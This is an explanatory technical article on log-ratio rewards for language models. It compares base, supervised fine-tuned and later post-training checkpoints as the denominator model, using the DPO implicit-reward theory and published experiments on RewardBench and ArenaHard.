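# Choosing the denominator model in log-ratio rewards: base, supervised and post-training checkpoints compared

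## What a log-ratio reward is, and the three candidates for its denominator

A log-ratio reward scores a language model's answer without requiring a separately trained judge. It is the answer's log-probability under one existing language model minus its log-probability under another. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the first model is called the numerator model and the second the denominator model. Developers want scores like this because training a chat model takes many judgements about which of two answers is better, and human judgements are slow and expensive to collect.

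The best-trained model available is a fairly easy choice for the numerator. The denominator is harder to choose because a modern chat model has several earlier versions, any of which could be used. The base model has only been pretrained. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model has also learned to imitate example answers. A post-training checkpoint is a copy saved later still, after some preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

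### How a language model scores an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to text. As Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. To score an answer that already exists, one runs the model over the prompt and the answer together and reads off the probability it gave to each token that in fact came next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. In practice everyone adds logarithms instead:

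log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer of T tokens, and π is the model. If a four-token answer gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, its total probability is 0.072 and its log-probability (in natural logarithms) is about −2.63. Each token's log-probability is at most zero, since no probability is above one. A model can score an answer it didn't write, so two models can score the same text.

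### Where the three candidates come from

Pretraining on a huge body of text gives a model its knowledge and fluency. According to *Lecture 1* of an online course on post-training, supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model the question-and-answer format, and often to repeat specific token sequences. Preference tuning comes next and changes whole answers by contrasting better ones with worse ones. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Many recipes finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

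Some developers publish the model after every training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists four versions of OLMo 2 7B: a base model, an SFT model, a DPO model and a final version after reinforcement learning. With the final version as the numerator, any of the other three could be the denominator.

Other families can reorder, skip or repeat these stages. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO, then one more alignment stage. One version of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so it has no SFT checkpoint to use as the denominator. Preference tuning can also run in rounds, each starting from the model the previous round produced, which leaves several post-training checkpoints to choose from.

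### Why not use one model's likelihood?

The option that needs the least compute is to drop the denominator and reward an answer for being probable under the numerator model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives this as the fallback when the denominator model is unavailable, setting that model's probability to 1 so that the reward depends only on the numerator model. But likelihood depends heavily on things that have little to do with whether an answer is good.

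Every extra token adds another negative term to the log-probability, so long answers tend to score lower. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a preference-tuning method with no reference model, deals with this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives the example of two sentences that are identical except that one has "only" where the other has "even". A tokenizer that splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" as one is enough to tilt the comparison.

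Averaging does not correct for rare words, though. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of grammatical sentences whose vocabulary runs from common to rare, log-probability per word fell steadily with rarity in every base model. The average drop from the most common group to the rarest was 2.58 per word. A rare technical term therefore lowers an answer's average log-probability even when it is the correct term.

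The worst problem is that a model's most likely response is often empty. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran an exact search for the most likely response to each of 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, that response was the empty string on 70.7% of prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. When LLaMA's most likely response wasn't empty, it often repeated the prompt.

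Yoshida and his co-authors show that even a perfect model could behave this way. Probability is divided among the many good wordings of an answer, so each one can be less likely than the empty answer, which has only one form. They imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which one of ten junk strings occasionally replaces the real abstract. A junk string becomes the most likely output once the replacement rate passes about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Sampling from that model would almost never produce junk, but ranking outputs by likelihood would put junk first. The problem gets worse as questions become more open-ended, which is where a preference reward is most needed.

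Preference tuning alone doesn't seem to fix this. *SimPO* cites a concurrent finding that, even after extensive tuning, DPO-trained models rank answers at about chance level by average log-likelihood.

Raw likelihood can still be a sensible reward when the scored text is the same for every attempt at a question, because its length and vocabulary then can't favour one attempt over another. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies rewards for this setting, which score a model's reasoning by how probable it makes a known correct answer. Log-ratio rewards are for the harder case, where the scored answers differ between attempts.

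### What the subtraction does

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, define the reward in the form most of the later work shares:

r(x, y) = log π_num(y | x) − log π_den(y | x)

The method, whose name is short for "density ratio of strong over weak", takes both models from the same family. The numerator is meant to be the better model on every dimension of human preference.

Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Answer A is "It depends on a number of factors." Answer B is "Starch recrystallises fastest just above freezing, and that firms the crumb." Let the numerator be a DPO model and the denominator the SFT model it came from, with these invented log-probabilities:

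| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator (DPO model) | −9 | −31 |
| Denominator (SFT model) | −10 | −38 |
| Log-ratio reward | +1 | +7 |

B gets the higher log-ratio reward because preference tuning made it about 1,100 times as likely as before, while A became only about 2.7 times as likely. A's log-likelihood is still 22 nats higher, which makes it more than three billion times as probable as B, but A is short, bland and easy for both models to predict.

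The denominator is meant to cancel the effects of length, rare words and blandness, which should influence both models about equally, and leave whatever the numerator's extra training added. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used a similar idea to generate text. It looked for tokens that were more probable under a large "expert" model than under a small "amateur" one, on the grounds that small models are even more prone to repetition and drifting off topic. Human raters judging coherence preferred the results 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method.

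Li and colleagues also found a weakness that log-ratio rewards inherit. In one of their examples, the token with the highest ratio was "NetMessage", which made no sense in context. The expert gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the ratio was about 40,000 even though both models gave the token almost no probability. They therefore excluded any token with less than a tenth of the probability the expert gave its top choice. The plain log-ratio reward has no such filter. Its absence probably matters less for ranking finished answers from a competent model than for reinforcement learning, where training actively searches for high-scoring outputs.

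The cancellation is only partial in any case, and what survives depends on the denominator. Take the empty answers again. Fine-tuning made them much less often the likeliest response, so a reward that subtracts the base model should include some credit for answering at all. If the denominator is an SFT model that has already learned to answer, most of that credit should disappear. For any three models the following holds exactly:

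log (π_final / π_base) = log (π_final / π_SFT) + log (π_SFT / π_base)

Subtracting the base model's log-probability instead of the SFT model's adds a second reward for whatever supervised fine-tuning changed. That helps if fine-tuning mostly taught the model to be helpful and correct, but if it mostly taught a house style and stock phrases, the reward will favor those. Using a later checkpoint as the denominator isolates the most recent training, but the difference may be too small to distinguish from noise. Which effect matters more may vary with the pair of models and the use.

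Theory supports a particular denominator in one special case, when the numerator model was trained from the denominator model by DPO or by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (a cost for drifting away from a reference model). The log-ratio is then called the implicit reward, and Lambert's *Lecture 6* derives it from the training objective up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt.

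### What people use it for, and how they test it

The most direct use of the log-ratio is labelling preference data. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt, labelled the one with the highest log-ratio as preferred and a random other one as rejected, and trained a model on the resulting pairs. The log-ratio can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Because it is a sum over tokens, one can split it by step in a chain of reasoning and score each step separately, which Xu and colleagues note has worked well in mathematics. Another use is distillation, where a student model learns from a stronger teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token, and the designer again has to decide what to subtract from the teacher's score.

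RewardBench is the usual test of the reward itself. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench*, assembled prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer, verified by humans. The reward function scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher. The result is the share of items it gets right, and guessing gives 50%. There are four main sections:

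| Section | Items | What separates the chosen answer from the rejected one |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough, correct reply against a clearly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Subtle differences, including trick questions |
| Safety | 740 | Refusing dangerous requests, and not refusing harmless ones that look dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code or correct mathematics against a flawed version |

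Lambert and colleagues built most of these pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand, so a high score doesn't directly measure what people like. They also made the chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, to catch reward models that favour long answers. The pairs are presumably worse at catching a reward biased towards short answers.

Papers also calculate overall scores differently. Lambert and colleagues include a fifth section of older preference datasets at half weight, while Xu and colleagues average only the four sections above. The DPO model Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B scores 74.8 by the first method and 77.2 by the second, although its scores on the four shared sections agree to within a tenth of a point. A gap of two or three points between papers may therefore be due entirely to the averaging method.

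ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2 test models instead of rewards. The model under test answers a fixed set of prompts, a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, and the score is the percentage of wins. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, because judge models tend to favour longer answers. Xu and colleagues chose ArenaHard as their measure of how well a model matches human preferences, citing its close agreement with human votes. Their tables give Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, 22.3 on ArenaHard and put its base model at zero. Researchers use these benchmarks to grade models trained on a log-ratio reward, and also to measure the alignment gap, the numerator's score minus the denominator's. (Both benchmarks call the opponent a "reference model", which has nothing to do with the reference model in DPO.)

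### Which model is "base"?

Papers in this area use "base" for different checkpoints, which can mislead readers. Lambert and colleagues call the denominator in DPO's reward the base model, and *Reward Auditor* uses the term for whatever model the numerator started from. In DPO that is typically an SFT model, so "dividing by the base model" can mean dividing by the SFT model. Model names can mislead too. Mistral-7B-Base-SFT-DPO, one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, has been through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and "Base" refers only to its starting point.

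There can be more than one candidate even among purely pretrained models. InternLM2-7B has two pretrained releases. According to *Coopshift* (2026), the SFT model descends from internlm2-base-7b, while internlm2-7b had additional pretraining. The base model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained in several stages with different data.

The label "SFT" can also be ambiguous. Xu and colleagues pair Zephyr-7B-beta, a DPO model that appears in many of these comparisons, with an SFT checkpoint called zephyr-7b-sft-full, but *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives Zephyr's parent as mistral-7b-sft-beta. Both checkpoints are fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, and either may do for a rough comparison, but the implicit reward is defined only against the model that DPO started from.

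## What the theory says about the denominator

A short calculation shows why the implicit reward needs the exact model that training started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) bases DPO on this calculation, which starts from the objective of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. DPO has the same objective but doesn't use reinforcement learning.

### From the training goal to the log-ratio

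Take a single prompt x. The developer has a reward r(x, y) for every possible answer y and a reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model. Training looks for the model π that maximises

E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers π generates. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

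Both terms are averages over π's answers, so they merge into one. Dividing by −β then turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E_{y∼π}[ log ( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x,y)/β} ) ) ]

The bottom of that fraction is the reference model's probability for the answer, scaled up when the reward is high. These scaled values don't add up to one across all answers, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Dividing each by their total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x,y)/β}, fixes that:

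π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^{r(x,y)/β} / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference and the reward, so training does not change it. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π*.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

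r(x, y) = β log ( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β [ log ( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − log ( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) ]

The part of the reward that depends only on the prompt does not cancel when comparing answers to different prompts. If an answer to one prompt scores +7 and an answer to another scores +3, the scores alone are no reason to think the +7 answer is better. This matters when filtering a dataset of mixed prompts to keep only the highest-scoring answers.

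This invented example has three possible answers and β = 1. The denominator in the last column is another model, which gives the answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio to the reference | Log-ratio to the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 | +0.38 |
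| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | +0.97 | −0.13 |

With the true reference, each log-ratio is the reward minus 1.03, which is log Z. With the other model, the best answer comes last.

DPO uses the same identity in the opposite direction. Rafailov and colleagues put the reward difference into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that gives the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). Training adjusts π to fit these chances to the human labels, while the reference in the loss stays frozen.

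The theory gives one correct denominator, the model inside the KL penalty or the DPO loss. This is nearly always the model that training started from, and which checkpoint that is depends on the recipe. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the base model when reinforcement learning starts straight from pretraining, the SFT model in the standard single-stage recipe, and the previous round's model when training runs in rounds.

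This denominator is "correct" only in the narrow sense that it recovers the reward that training optimised. If that reward came from sparse or noisy labels, recovering it perfectly gives a mediocre judge, and a theoretically wrong denominator could rank answers better. Xu and colleagues report this ranking advantage for models trained by repeated DPO.

### How well the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum. Real runs stop early, use limited data and can go wrong in ways that distort the ratio. Lambert points out that the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so a model can lower its loss while both answers become less likely. The lost probability moves to answers outside the pair, so their log-ratios rise even though no annotator has judged them.

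Reinforcement learning can miss the optimum by a wider margin. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem where the starting model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, then runs REINFORCE, the simple algorithm behind several popular ones, with exact gradients. At first the average reward keeps rising while the probability of the best answer collapses to almost nothing, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't fix this, because a penalty strong enough to prevent the collapse also keeps the model far from the optimum, and one weak enough to let the model get there also allows the collapse. A checkpoint saved during the collapse would give the best answer a very negative log-ratio, even with the theoretically correct denominator. The problem is a worst case built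 for a proof, but Huang and colleagues expect similar collapses in real training.

Many current recipes also have no explicit KL penalty and instead clip the size of each update. Oh and colleagues argue that the theory still applies, because keeping every probability ratio to the reference within 1 ± ε keeps the KL divergence below roughly ε²/2. In PPO-style training, however, the clipping is relative to the model that generated the latest batch of answers, so the bound covers one update and gives little information about how far the model moves over a whole run. A model can also stay close to the reference without being the optimum of a KL-penalised objective.

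The next assumption is that β is known. With one pair of models, any positive β gives the same ranking of two answers, but the size of the preference depends on β. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. If one answer's log-ratio is 10 higher than another's, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers it at β = 0.1 and a 99% chance at β = 0.5. Anyone who filters pairs by margin, or adds a log-ratio to another reward, needs to know β.

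Finally, an answer's ratio means little unless the reference gives that answer a non-negligible probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the support condition that anything the numerator can produce must also be possible under the denominator. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every token at least a tiny probability. But a model has had little training pressure to get its tiny probabilities right, and the "NetMessage" example from contrastive decoding shows how large a ratio two of them can produce.

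The whole-answer formula also fails for agents, whose transcripts mix the model's own tokens with tool outputs and user replies. Oh and colleagues show that when this outside text is unpredictable, the log-ratio no longer equals the reward, because terms for the expected value of future states don't cancel. At the optimum, it instead equals β⁻¹ times the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the model's average action at that point. The log-ratio is still useful for scoring single steps, but summing it over the steps doesn't recover the total reward.

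### A base denominator adds the supervised stage

If the correct denominator is the SFT model, dividing by the base model instead adds the supervised stage's own log-ratio, by the identity from the previous section:

log (π_DPO / π_base) = log (π_DPO / π_SFT) + log (π_SFT / π_base)

The DPO/SFT term is the implicit reward from preference tuning, and the split holds whether or not training reached its optimum.

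Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous. Answer A is a refusal and answer B is a harmful compliance. The log-probabilities are invented:

| | A (refusal) | B (harmful compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −50 | −60 |
| SFT model | −48 | −40 |
| DPO model | −42 | −41 |
| DPO/SFT log-ratio | +6 | −1 |
| SFT/base log-ratio | +2 | +20 |
| DPO/base log-ratio | +8 | +19 |

The demonstrations in this example mostly showed an assistant doing what people asked, so supervised fine-tuning made the compliance (B) about 485 million times as likely. Preference tuning then raised the probability of the refusal (A) and slightly lowered that of the compliance. With the SFT model as the denominator, A scores 7 higher than B. With the base model, B scores 11 higher than A, because the reward then also includes the supervised stage, which raised B's log-probability by 18 more than A's.

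The outcome under the base denominator also depends on β. An ideal DPO run with a third of the β would have tripled the preference margin from 7 to 21, enough to exceed the 18 and put A ahead. The winner would change because of a training setting, even though the annotators' preferences stayed the same. Under the SFT denominator, A wins at both values of β.

With different training data, the base denominator could be the better choice. If the demonstrations had included careful refusals, the SFT/base term would also have favoured A, and the base denominator would have given a wider and probably more reliable margin. If the preference data had contained nothing like this prompt, the DPO/SFT term might be mostly noise, and the only real evidence would come from the supervised stage.

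People often can't choose the denominator freely, because developers rarely release every checkpoint. Oh and colleagues say this is why they used publicly available pairs, such as Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-9B-Base. If supervised fine-tuning came between those two releases, their ratio includes its effect.

### Repeated rounds

The same arithmetic works for any number of stages. Let π₀ be the model before preference tuning and π_T the model after T rounds, each of which used the previous round's model as its reference. Then

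log (π_T / π₀) = log (π₁ / π₀) + log (π₂ / π₁) + … + log (π_T / π_{T−1})

If every round reached its optimum, the log-ratio of the final model to π₀ equals r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + … + r_T/β_T plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where r_t and β_t are the reward and the KL strength in round t. Dividing by the previous round's model isolates the last reward, while dividing by π₀ gives a weighted sum of all the rewards, with more weight on the rounds that had a weaker KL penalty.

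When all the rounds use the same reward, the sum ranks answers in the same order as a single round would, but with larger margins. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers the case where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each exact update then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^{1/β}. If β = 2 and the model starts out right 10% of the time, it is right about 94% of the time after ten rounds. The last round raises its accuracy from 91% to 94%. The log-ratio for that round separates right from wrong answers by 0.5, while the log-ratio over all ten rounds separates them by 5.

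In a real run, each round also adds some error. If the errors are independent, ten rounds multiply the signal by ten and the typical error by only about three, so the older denominator should rank answers more accurately. This seems to me the best theoretical argument for using a denominator older than the previous checkpoint.

Newer training methods make the previous checkpoint an even weaker choice. Huang and colleagues propose repeatedly resetting the KL reference to the most recent model, with a strong penalty each time. Each step is then small and easy to learn, and the steps still add up to the best model. In their demonstration, they reset the reference every 100 gradient steps, so the final reference is almost identical to the finished model. A literal reading of the theory would still make that reference the denominator, but the ratio would hold almost no usable signal. Because the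 reward stays the same throughout, the checkpoint from the start of the run gives the same ranking in theory and a far larger margin. Oh and colleagues reach a similar rule of thumb, that a denominator too close can't separate good actions from bad ones, while one too far away mostly picks up generic differences between the models.

Summing does harm when the rounds rewarded different things. Suppose an early round used a reward model that overvalued long answers, and the developers then replaced it. If the later rounds are neutral about length, the sum keeps the old bias, but the last round's ratio does not. If the later rounds penalise padding, the two effects offset each other. A flaw that every round shares grows as fast as the signal, so going back further neither helps nor hurts the ranking. An early denominator is therefore safest when all the rounds after it used the same trusted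 reward. Using the base model as the denominator is a bigger step because it also includes supervised fine-tuning, which had no explicit reward.

### Supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

On one view, SFT/base is meaningful as a reward because any log-ratio of a fine-tuned model to its pretrained model is. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum of KL-penalised training from its pretrained model when the reward is log(π_fine-tuned / π_pretrained) and β is 1. This is true by construction, so it can't show that the reward is a good one, but it lets them treat the ratio as a record of what fine-tuning changed that can be applied to other pretrained models.

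They tested this by adding a small model's ratio to the log-probabilities of a much larger pretrained model. The combination captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a fully fine-tuned large model has over the small one. In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model can't supply the city, but its ratio to the small pretrained model strongly favours places over dates, and the large model supplies the right place. The ratio captured the tendency to answer the question asked, while the knowledge came from pretraining. If that pattern is general, a base denominator adds credit for responding appropriately but little for factual accuracy.

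Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, offer a less circular argument. They start with the goal of matching expert demonstrations while staying close to the base model. They rewrite this as a search over rewards, each with its own KL-penalised optimum, and substitute the closed-form solution above. When mismatch with the demonstrations is measured by total variation distance, the problem reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On this reading, supervised fine-tuning learns an implicit reward of the same form as DPO's, with the base model as its reference.

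Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge a weak point in the argument. The base model's log-probability enters the final objective only as a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient and nothing keeps the SFT model near the base. They suggest a lower learning rate as a substitute and report gains of up to 6 points in win rate after DPO. The reduction also relies on a step that is valid only for rewards between −½ and ½ under the usual definition of total variation distance. With β = 1, the +20 in the refusal example is far outside that range.

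Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) reach a different result in *Beyond Imitation* using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would make an expert's behaviour optimal. They prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of one such method. Their version regularises the learner towards randomness instead of towards the base model, and the reward for a whole answer is log π_SFT(y | x), up to a term that depends only on the prompt, with no base model in the formula. The two theories can rank the same answers differently, because log π_SFT and log(π_SFT / π_base) differ by the base model's log-probability, which varies from answer to answer.

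Li, Vu and colleagues still subtract a denominator term, for the practical reason that raw likelihood favours short answers. They compute it with the SFT model's own checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning. They used this reward to train four SFT models further and had GPT-4o compare the results with the originals. On ArenaHard, the LLaMA-3.1-8B version won 62.5% of comparisons with the halfway checkpoint subtracted and 46.4% with nothing subtracted, so without the subtraction the extra training made the model worse. Results were also worse when the checkpoint came from much earlier or much later in fine-tuning. These experiments give good support for using a denominator, but little for choosing the base model in particular.

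More simply, with enough data the SFT model approximates whoever wrote the demonstrations, so SFT/base measures how much more likely that writer is to give an answer than the base model is. Its usefulness as a reward therefore depends on who wrote the demonstrations. Vicuna, one of the models Mitchell and colleagues used, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so its ratio to the base model largely measures how much an answer resembles ChatGPT's.

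Ordinary fine-tuning also includes no examples of bad answers. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) tries to address this by pairing each demonstration with an answer the model wrote itself, then raising the log-ratio of the demonstration and lowering that of the model's answer. Without a contrast of this kind, the SFT/base ratio may be poor at distinguishing a good answer from an almost-good one in the same style.

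Still, demonstrations contain information that preference labels lack. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue for learning a single reward from both, especially when preference data is scarce. They also warn that demonstrations alone are a poor guide to safety, where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable has to be precise. The refusal example requires that kind of precision.

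Their method gives the demonstrations an adjustable weight, and a log-ratio reward could have one too:

log (π_DPO / π_SFT) + λ · log (π_SFT / π_base)

The denominator is the SFT model when λ is 0 and the base model when λ is 1, but the theory gives no reason to prefer these two values to those in between. In the refusal example, A wins whenever λ is below about 0.39.

### Models from separate training runs

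In many possible pairs, neither model was trained from the other. The formula still applies in a weak sense. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, note that under mild conditions any model can be treated as a reward-tuned version of any other. The log-ratio is then the reward for a hypothetical training run that would turn the denominator model into the numerator model. It reflects every difference between the two, including differences in pretraining data and formatting habits, and there is no reason for it to track human preferences in particular.

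Christian and colleagues computed this reward with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the numerator and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B as the denominator, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored just above the lowest token, a formatting mark for bold text. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tried. These scores are informative about how the two families differ, but using them as a reward would teach a model to prefer freedom to love and to use less bold text.

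To get even that result, they had to multiply each token's log-ratio by the average of its two probabilities, because junk tokens like "NetMessage" otherwise got extreme scores. The weighting pushes those scores towards zero. It suits one-word answers, but for a full paragraph both probabilities are tiny and shrink with every added token, so the weighting would bring back much of the length bias that the denominator was meant to remove.

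Sibling models, which share an ancestor, are an intermediate case. If two models A and B both come from the same SFT model, then

log (π_A / π_B) = log (π_A / π_SFT) − log (π_B / π_SFT)

The log-ratio is A's implicit reward minus B's. If B learned little from its preference tuning, the difference is close to A's implicit reward. If both learned the same preferences equally well, those preferences cancel, leaving only whatever else differed between the two runs.

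## A test of 221 model pairs: alignment gap and ranking accuracy

The theory is precise only for matched pairs. Xu and colleagues scored 221 pairs of existing models, most of them unmatched. They wanted a rule for choosing pairs because DPO's implicit reward had worked well for some models and badly for others, and they cite this inconsistency as one reason few people use the reward. They first called their method CDR, for customized density ratio, and later renamed it Dr. SoW.

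Under the strong-over-weak hypothesis, a log-ratio reward ranks answers more accurately when the alignment gap between its two models is wider. If this is right, we can compare pairs of models by subtracting one benchmark score from the other in each pair, without knowing how the models were trained.

### How the grid works

Xu and colleagues collected ten checkpoints from the Llama-3-8B family and eleven from the Mistral-7B family. They list these ArenaHard scores:

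| Checkpoint | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| RRHF | – | 6.9 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| SLiC-HF | – | 7.3 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 7.5 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 9.9 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| SimPO | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 22.3 | – |

The rows from CPO to SimPO are models tuned with different preference methods. According to Xu and colleagues, only DPO and R-DPO (a variant that discourages long answers) directly fit the implicit reward from the previous section. CPO, RRHF, ORPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO don't use a reference model. The SimPO model's probabilities can still be divided by the SFT model's, but DPO theory gives no reason to expect the ratio to be a good reward.

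The test covered every pair of models within a family and plotted each pair's accuracy on RewardBench against its alignment gap. For example, with the Mistral SimPO model as the numerator and the SFT model as the denominator, the gap is 16.6 − 1.3 = 15.3.

### What they found

Ranking accuracy rose with the alignment gap, from around 50% (no better than guessing) when the gap was close to zero. With a base or SFT model as the denominator, almost any preference-tuned model as the numerator gave an effective reward, including models trained without a reference model.

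The last result is the most useful in practice, because it means a pair can rank answers well without satisfying the assumptions of the DPO derivation. Someone who finds a good chat model online can try it as a numerator without knowing what loss its developers used.

Xu and colleagues describe one numerator, R-DPO, in more detail. Accuracy was high when they divided by the base, SFT, KTO, RRHF, SLiC-HF or IPO model, all of which they consider less aligned than R-DPO. It dropped noticeably when the denominator was a stronger model than R-DPO. This must be the Mistral R-DPO model, because RRHF and SLiC-HF appear only in the Mistral family. Its gaps to those six denominators range from 9.9 (base) to 2.4 (IPO).

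### The repeated-DPO ladder

A separate experiment used models from repeated rounds of DPO to compare the denominator that theory recommends, the previous round's model, with older ones. Xu and colleagues tried every combination of five checkpoints in each family:

| Checkpoint | Llama ArenaHard | Gain over previous checkpoint | Mistral ArenaHard | Gain over previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
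| Base | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| SFT | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| DPO, round 1 | 15.9 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| DPO, round 2 | 35.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| DPO, round 3 | 41.2 | 5.3 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

The base model was consistently a better denominator than the previous round's model. Xu and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward is an "empirically suboptimal special case" of the strong-over-weak reward.

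The second Llama round is the most surprising case because its reference model was already 20 points behind, a wider gap than in all but two pairs in the main grid. Noise from a narrow gap therefore can't easily explain why the base model did better. Either accuracy keeps improving as the gap grows well beyond 20 points, or something other than the gap helped the base model.

The way the later rounds were labelled probably explains this. The second- and third-round checkpoints come from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to do without an external reward function, although Xu and colleagues describe the labels as coming from one. For each prompt, Chen, Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the current model and scored them with that model's own implicit reward, minus a length penalty. The highest-scoring answer became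 the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. They then mixed in some of the preference data from the first round.

So the reward behind round 2 was partly copied from what round 1 had learned, and the reward behind round 3 was partly copied from the round-2 reward. Chen and colleagues warn that the implicit reward only approximates human preferences, which is why they added the older data. Dividing the round-3 model by the round-2 model recovers, at best, the round-3 reward, which is the least reliable. Using an older model as the denominator also recovers what was learned in round 1, the only round trained entirely on the original preference data.

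On this reading, the ladder is consistent with the theory, which implies only that the latest round's reward can be recovered, whether that reward is good or bad. The result also supports the earlier argument for using a denominator older than the previous checkpoint.

This is weaker evidence for the base model in particular, because the SFT model also predates all three rounds, and Xu and colleagues report that it too beat the previous round's model as a denominator. Round 1 is the only row where the theoretical choice is the SFT model itself. If the base model's advantage also held there, that is direct evidence for including the supervised stage, but from only two numerators. The Mistral comparison also isn't quite fair, because the round-1 model is Zephyr-7B-beta and the SFT checkpoint used here is apparently not that model's true parent.

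### Two recommendations and an exception

Based on these results, Xu and colleagues recommend pairing the best-aligned numerator available with a denominator that has had no preference tuning, such as a base or SFT model. They also recommend taking both models from the same family and, if the denominator is an SFT model, using a numerator preference-tuned from it. They argue that this makes the benchmark gap easier to interpret, since unrelated models differ in many ways besides alignment.

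The recommendations don't settle whether to use the base or the SFT model as the denominator, and they conflict slightly. The base model always gives the wider gap. But an SFT model and a numerator tuned from it are a matched pair, or close to one, and if the numerator was tuned with DPO, their log-ratio is exactly the implicit reward that the paper calls suboptimal.

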